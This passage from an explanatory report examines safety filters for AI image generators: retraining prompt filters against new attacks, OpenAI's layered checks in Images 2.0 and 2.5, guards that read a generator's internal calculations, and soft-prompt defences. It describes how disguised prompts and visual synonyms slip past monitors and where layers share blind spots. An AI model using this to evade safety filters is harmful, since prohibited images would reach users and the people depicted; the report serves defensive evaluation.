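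The original filter already caught 97 percent of harmful prompts in disguise B, but it also blocked 67 percent of harmless prompts in that form. Retraining cut the false positive rate to under 2 percent and kept recall about the same. For gambling, recall rose from 43 to 99 percent and the false positive rate fell from 18 to 1.5 percent. Scores on the six public tests stayed about the same or improved slightly over the six rounds.

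A round took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Sangfor closed 14 of 15 new threats this way in two months. The exception used a language with little training text, and the models that wrote the examples were weak in it too. An image company could have the same problem if its generator understood a language better than the models that write its training prompts.

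These figures come from the company's own product, which handled only single text requests or exchanges. For images, a developer would also have to generate pictures and label what they show, which could slow each round.

The 16 to 24 hours also exclude the time before Sangfor's staff confirm a threat. Cutting the retraining time from 65 hours to 16 shortens the total by only 16 percent if a company takes ten days to notice a gap, but by more than half if it takes one day.

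Automatic detection can reduce this delay, but it also misses some prompts. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a text filter that retrains when it detects out-of-distribution prompts. It reached its best result against each new type of attack after 2 to 38 update steps, with a median of 2, and kept its earlier abilities. When Ming and colleagues tested it on the two kinds of misinformation, its detector never reacted because the prompts looked ordinary, so the filter never adapted. Sangfor's method also looks for prompts whose meaning is far from the training data, but it alerts staff only after collecting at least 30 similar ones. A few people using a new technique privately might never produce that many.

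Filters that are updated quickly also need to be tested fairly. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) recommends keeping all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split between development and test data, since a filter could otherwise pass by recognising near-copies. It also limits how many examples can come from one source, so that no one person dominates the sample. Sangfor still requires human confirmation before each round, partly to make it harder for outsiders to corrupt the training data.

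Peng and colleagues argue that rapid response works best when a single failure does little damage and the developer can spot it in time. Many pictures of copyrighted characters may meet those conditions. A sexual picture of a real person can do serious harm as soon as someone shares it, even if the company retrains its filter the next day.

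## What can catch the requests that broader training misses?

Retraining comes after the first failures, so a company also needs protection against prompts its filter hasn't learned to recognise. A second check can provide that protection, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, it measured how much the mistakes of its two layers overlap. The prompt layer consists of text classifiers that screen requests, and the image layer is the reasoning model that monitors the pictures. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce prohibited pictures and generated 3,112 images from them. A grading model judged each image ten times, and by consensus 685 of them (22.0 percent) broke the policy. OpenAI then checked whether each layer alone would have stopped those 685.

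| | Image layer caught | Image layer missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt layer caught | 469 | 60 | 529 |
| Prompt layer missed | 129 | 27 | 156 |
| Total | 598 | 87 | 685 |

The image layer caught 87.3 percent of the violating images and the prompt layer 77.2 percent. Together they caught 658, or 96.1 percent.

### How much does the second layer add?

If the two layers' mistakes were unrelated, the chance that both missed an image would be the product of their miss rates:

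(87 / 685) × (156 / 685) = 0.127 × 0.228 = 0.029

The layers together would then catch 97.1 percent and miss about 20 images instead of 27. The difference suggests that the two layers tend to miss some of the same images. The prompt layer caught 78 percent of the images that the image layer caught, but only 69 percent of those the image layer missed. The evidence is weak, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20.

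Shared blind spots could lower combined recall far more than this. If the prompt layer had missed all 87 images that the image layer missed, combined recall would have stayed at the image layer's 87.3 percent. If the two layers had no misses in common, it would have been 100 percent.

The overlap also determines which training examples are worth collecting. Suppose new examples taught the prompt layer to catch 100 of the 129 images that only the image layer had caught. The prompt layer's recall would rise from 77 to 92 percent, but the system would stop no additional images. If the examples instead taught it to catch 10 of the 27 images that both layers had missed, its recall would rise by only 1.5 points, but the number of prohibited images reaching users would fall by more than a third. A team that judged the examples by the prompt layer's recall alone would wrongly prefer the first set.

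### Fewer violations, but harder ones

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which can search the web and reason about a request before generating an image. OpenAI ran the same prompts through this mode more than once because the first run produced too few violating images to measure recall well.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 22.0% | 6.7% |
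| Recall, image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall, prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall, both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Recall, both together, if mistakes were unrelated | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| Missed violations, share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Both layers did much worse in thinking mode. Their mistakes overlapped hardly more than expected by chance, so the lower combined recall comes from each layer being weaker on these images.

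OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn adversarial requests into safe ones. Per 3,112 images, thinking mode produced about 208 violations, compared with 685 in standard mode, but the number that both of the other layers missed only fell from 27 to 26. If the 208 had been a random sample of the 685, those layers would have missed about eight. The generator's training therefore seems to have removed mostly images that the other layers would have stopped anyway. The remaining cases were probably harder, since the model presumably makes requests safe most reliably when they are obviously prohibited.

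Errors by the grading model could explain part of the drop. If it wrongly marked 0.5 percent of all images as violations, those errors would make up about 2 percent of the violations in standard mode and 7 percent in thinking mode, because thinking mode produced fewer real violations. A layer that correctly passed those images would appear to have missed violations. Ten judgements per image reduce random errors but not consistent ones.

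### Images 2.5 and the limits of a fixed test

In September 2026, OpenAI compared Images 2.0 with Sunburst and Flare, the two models behind Images 2.5, on the same adversarial prompts.

| Model | Harmless picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

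Sunburst showed a third fewer prohibited pictures than Images 2.0, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two systems had different outcomes, and found no significant difference in prohibited pictures shown, overall or for any subject. The increase in harmless pictures was significant for both models, so the clearer improvement was in what the generators drew.

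The results by subject show where the system depends most on its blocks. The last column below, calculated from OpenAI's figures for Sunburst, excludes prompts that gave a harmless picture and shows how often the remaining prompts produced a picture that reached the user.

| Subject | Harmless picture | Blocked | Prohibited picture shown | Shown, as a share of the last two outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
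| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |

For sexual content, the generator rarely produced a harmless alternative, but the blocks stopped nearly everything. For wrongdoing, the generator usually drew something harmless, but when it didn't, the blocks let a prohibited picture through for more than a fifth of those prompts. Nudity is visible in a picture, while the danger of a picture about a crime may lie in what it explains, which is probably harder to judge. The numbers are small, however. The percentages fit a group of 245 prompts with 7 prohibited pictures shown, in which case the true share let through by the blocks could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 39 percent.

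The card doesn't report separate results for each layer, so it doesn't show whether the requests they miss overlap more than before. They might, because Images 2.5 uses language models for the first check and a reasoning model for the later one, and two models of a similar kind may make the same mistake on a request.

OpenAI cautions that the results apply to a fixed set of prompts, so they don't show what happens when people adapt to the new system. Results from different cards also aren't comparable. For example, Images 2.0 let through about 0.9 percent in the April test and 1.64 percent in the September one.

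New features can also make an old test less relevant. Images 2.6, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can produce animated GIFs. A checker trained on still pictures could miss something that appears in only a few frames or is clear only from the movement, and a test made of still pictures wouldn't detect the problem.

### Guards inside the generator

A disguised prompt works only if the generator still produces the prohibited picture, so the prohibited content has to appear somewhere in the generator's calculations, even if the wording hides it from an outside filter. A filter that reads those calculations could therefore catch prompts that an outside filter misses. This approach also reduces the mismatch between what the filter and the generator have learned.

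Most downloadable image generators work by diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Guided by those numbers, the generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image forms. A guard can check the encoded prompt before the first step or the partly formed image at a later one.

*InGuard* describes a system of the same name from the Chinese company Alibaba that does both. A small network first uses the output of the generator's own text encoder to grade the prompt for pornography, gore and five copyrighted characters. It refuses the worst prompts, unless they are only about a character, and passes the harmless ones. For pornography, it graded 93.0 to 93.8 percent of prompts correctly, depending on the generator, compared with 90.7 percent for the better of two filters built on separate language models. It also raised fewer false alarms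 (3.8 to 6.6 percent, compared with 8.0 percent), even though it added less than a tenth as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

For prompts in between, InGuard alters the encoding and lets generation continue. It represents each of 34 concepts, listed in English and Chinese, as a direction in the encoder's space. It then removes the part of a word's encoding that points towards the concept and keeps the rest. For example, if a concept pointed along the first of two axes, a word encoded as (3, 4) would become (0, 4). InGuard estimates which words carry the concept by replacing each in turn and encoding the prompt again, and it alters those words most.

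This step made 30 to 68 percent of the unsafe pictures safe, depending on the generator, but that figure doesn't measure whether the user still got the picture they had asked for. Like any list-based method, it can also miss what isn't listed. For example, a visual synonym such as "red liquid" may not point towards any listed concept.

#### Looking at a half-finished picture

InGuard's last check can catch harm that the wording doesn't reveal. About halfway through generation, it estimates the finished picture and runs a classifier on the estimate. The generators in the test learned to follow a straight line from noise to picture. If x₀ is the noise, x₁ the finished picture and t the fraction of the way along the line, the current state is:

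xₜ = t × x₁ + (1 − t) × x₀

At each step the generator predicts the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, the full change from noise to picture. Substituting v into the first equation gives:

x₁ = xₜ + (1 − t) × v

For example, if one number in the picture starts at 2 and should end at 10, it is 6 at the halfway point and v is 8. The estimate is 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. Real predictions of v are imperfect, so the estimate is approximate, but it takes almost no extra computation because the generator has already calculated v.

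A classifier run on these estimates scored 0.3 to 1.7 points lower on F1 than one run on finished images. When it stops a request, the system skips at least half of the generation steps.

The classifier also needed fewer labelled examples after preliminary training on ordinary photographs converted into the generator's internal format. On one generator, it reached an F1 of 90.2 with a pool of 5,000 safety examples, while a version without that training needed 20,000 to reach about the same score. The difference shrank to 0.8 points when both had 50,000 examples.

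#### What InGuard's results measure

The Alibaba team tested InGuard on 10,000 prompts that a vision-language model wrote from real images. The team compared it with a conventional guard that uses a prompt filter and a separate checker for finished pictures. A request counts as safe if the system blocks it or the final picture is harmless. A harmless request counts as disturbed if the system blocks it or changes the picture's meaning.

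| Generator | Safe, no guard | Safe, conventional guard | Safe, InGuard | Disturbed, conventional guard | Disturbed, InGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 51.0% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 47.7% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 10.6% | 4.5% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 44.3% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 9.3% | 3.5% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 56.7% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 10.1% | 2.8% |
| InternVL-U | 48.2% | 97.9% | 98.2% | 9.5% | 3.1% |

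InGuard's safety rate of 97.9 to 98.8 percent was hardly better than the conventional guard's, except on FLUX.2-klein, where it halved the share of unsafe results. Its main gain was disturbing 57.5 to 73.5 percent fewer harmless requests. Some of that gain may come from the choice of thresholds, because the comparison didn't match them between the two guards.

These results provide little evidence about unfamiliar prompts, because the training and test prompts came from the same process and the team separated them only by source image. A test prompt could therefore closely resemble the training prompts in style and subject. The team tested only three kinds of harm and named adversarial rewriting and unfamiliar generators as subjects for future work.

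### Reading the guidance signal

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard on prompts less like its training examples. The guard uses classifier-free guidance, a calculation that many generators already make. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the user's prompt and another with a blank prompt, then pushes the picture in the direction of the difference so that it follows the prompt more closely.

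At steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, the guard takes the difference between the generator's internal activations in the two calculations and reduces it to averages and typical sizes. A linear classifier turns these into a risk score, and the system stops the request after step 15 if the score is too high. Stopping early saved 61 to 72 percent of the generation time on those requests.

Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator and type of harm, using 144 plain examples of the harm and 256 harmless prompts. They used no adversarial prompts in training, but tested on several collections of them and on ordinary unsafe prompts. The table gives average recall at a 5 percent false positive rate, with the range across five generators. IGD and Wukong are earlier detectors that also examine pictures during generation.

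| Detector | What it reads | Recall |
|---|---|---:|
| NSFW Text Classifier | Prompt | 25.0% |
| Latent Guard | Encoded prompt | 40.3–42.8% |
| Wukong | Generator's internal features | 76.2–86.9% |
| IGD | Predicted noise | 75.9–90.8% |
| Li and colleagues' method | Difference made by the prompt | 92.4–95.8% |

The detectors that used the generator's calculations did far better than those that used only the prompt. The new method was trained only on plain examples but still had high recall on disguised prompts, which supports the idea that different wordings of the same request produce similar calculations inside the generator. It caught 88 percent of the nudity prompts and 85 percent of the violence prompts even when it used only step 5.

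The figures, however, count unsafe prompts rather than unsafe pictures. Many prompts in older collections no longer produce anything prohibited. When the Alibaba team ran I2P's sexual prompts through five recent generators, only 3 to 16 percent of the pictures were pornographic. A guard that catches nearly every prompt in such a collection may mostly be blocking requests that would have produced harmless pictures.

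The method also wrongly flags some harmless prompts close to the boundary. On 1,600 of them from OVERT, the over-refusal test, it flagged 5.3 percent on one generator and 8.3 percent on another, even after adapting to 200 similar prompts. Latent Guard flagged 16.4 and 14.2 percent.

The approach also covers only the harms for which someone has supplied examples, and it can't work on a generator that skips the blank-prompt calculation, as some fast ones do. It may check too early to catch visual synonyms, which come to resemble the prohibited concept only in the later steps, as the research on AEGIS found. InGuard's check at the halfway point is more likely to catch them, and a check of the finished picture is most likely to. Neither InGuard nor Li and colleagues' method has separate results for visual synonyms.

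### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

A detector can also learn from harmless prompts alone and flag anything unlike them. A simple version encodes a large collection of harmless prompts and flags any new prompt that is further than a set threshold from its nearest neighbours in the collection. Nobody has to define the harm first, so the detector could catch a kind of request that no policy mentions. It also doesn't rely on a classifier's confidence, which can stay high on unfamiliar input.

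But distance measures how unusual a prompt is, not how harmful it is. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the detector flags as unfamiliar 200 of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then flag 9,990 harmless requests, so only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct. It would also miss the 800 harmful requests that look ordinary, including most visual synonyms.

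The wrongful flags would repeatedly affect the same people, because someone who collects antique surgical instruments or writes in a rare language will keep sending prompts that look unusual.

Li and colleagues make more limited use of harmless prompts. They build their risk score from harmful and harmless examples, but set the threshold using harmless prompts alone. With 200 harmless prompts set aside, the system blocks a request if at most 14 of them scored at least as high. This keeps the expected false positive rate below 7.5 percent if future harmless requests come from the same distribution as the 200. The guarantee doesn't hold for a group of users whose requests are missing from that sample, and it doesn't cover how many harmful requests the system will catch.

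An unfamiliarity detector is more useful for deciding which requests need a closer look. In the example, sending all 10,190 flagged requests to a slower reasoning model would add work on only 1 percent of traffic, and most innocent users would notice at most a delay. Annotators could also label a sample of those requests for the next round of training, which would help find the confident mistakes that active learning tends to miss.

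### Changing what the generator draws

Another approach is to make the generator less likely to produce a prohibited picture, regardless of what the filters block. *PromptSafe* (Jing, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this without changing the generator. It trains a short list of numbers, called a soft prompt, which the system places in front of the user's encoded prompt to steer the picture.

The training data consist of 572 pairs of prompts. GPT-4o rewrote unsafe prompts as safe ones, and the researchers kept a pair only if the two prompts had similar meanings and the new one produced a picture that an image checker passed. The soft prompt then learns to make the generator treat the unsafe prompt like its safe rewrite. Let u be the generator's noise prediction for the unsafe prompt, s its prediction for the safe rewrite, and a its prediction for the unsafe prompt with the soft prompt added.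 The loss for a pair is:

max(0, ‖a − s‖² − ‖a − u‖² + M)

The first loss reaches zero once a is closer to s than to u by at least the margin M, measured in squared distance. A second loss keeps the soft prompt from altering the generator's predictions for the safe rewrites.

To further protect harmless requests, a separate classifier gives each prompt a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the system multiplies the soft prompt by that score. A score near 0 almost switches off the defence. The classifier is therefore another prompt filter with its own training distribution. If it gives an unfamiliar harmful prompt a low score, the soft prompt will do little, even if it would have worked at full strength.

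Jing and colleagues tested the defence on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are also useful because its developers trained it on filtered data. The table shows the share of pictures that an image checker classified as unsafe.

| Subject | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1, filtered training data | Stable Diffusion 1.4 with PromptSafe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual | 72.6% | 48.8% | 2.0% |
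| Violent | 28.4% | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| Political | 32.8% | 36.3% | 4.5% |
| Disturbing | 18.9% | 18.4% | 2.0% |
| Average | 38.2% | 34.3% | 2.4% |

PromptSafe reduced the average from 38.2 to 2.4 percent with no measurable delay, and pictures from harmless prompts matched their descriptions almost as well as before. But it was trained on these same four subjects. The checker that graded the pictures also appears to have screened the training pairs, so any harm it can't recognise would go undetected in both steps. Jing and colleagues report that the defence also generalises to self-harm, hate and illegal activity, which it was not trained on.

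The safe codebook had a smaller effect on related subjects. It lowered the average harm score across subjects close to violence from 0.48 to 0.35, although that score isn't comparable with PromptSafe's percentages.

Filtering the training data did much less than PromptSafe to prevent unsafe pictures. Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced about a third fewer unsafe sexual pictures than version 1.4 but slightly more violent and political ones. The versions differ in other ways, including their text encoders, so filtering may not account for all of these changes. *No Safe Dose* provides stronger evidence that filtering isn't enough, because its generator was trained only on pictures judged safe and still produced unsafe ones.

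A company should test changes such as thinking mode together with its other safety layers. If a generator makes 70 percent fewer violating pictures, but the filters would have caught nearly all of those anyway, users see about as many prohibited pictures as before. The company may still save computation and refuse fewer people, since users get a safe picture instead of a block.

### Finding what got through

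Testing a generator's abilities may reveal harms before users find them, including harms that live checks can't stop because nobody has defined them. For Images 2.5, OpenAI had the models answer biology and cybersecurity questions by writing their reasoning and a final answer inside a picture. It graded the answers with the same criteria it uses for language models. Neither image model reached OpenAI's threshold for high capability in either field, but the company kept its special policy on biological risk as a precaution.

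OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse. Reasoning models look for patterns, people review cases, and the company suspends some accounts where the misuse continues. These reviews can reveal a harmful purpose spread over several requests that each looked acceptable, but they don't remove a picture that someone has already saved.

Some protections can stay with an image after it is generated. OpenAI attaches metadata that records where an image came from and adds an invisible watermark, and with Images 2.5 it adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. These markers can help expose a fake photograph of a politician that got past every filter. They do much less for the person in a sexual deepfake, who is harmed even if everyone knows the picture is artificial.
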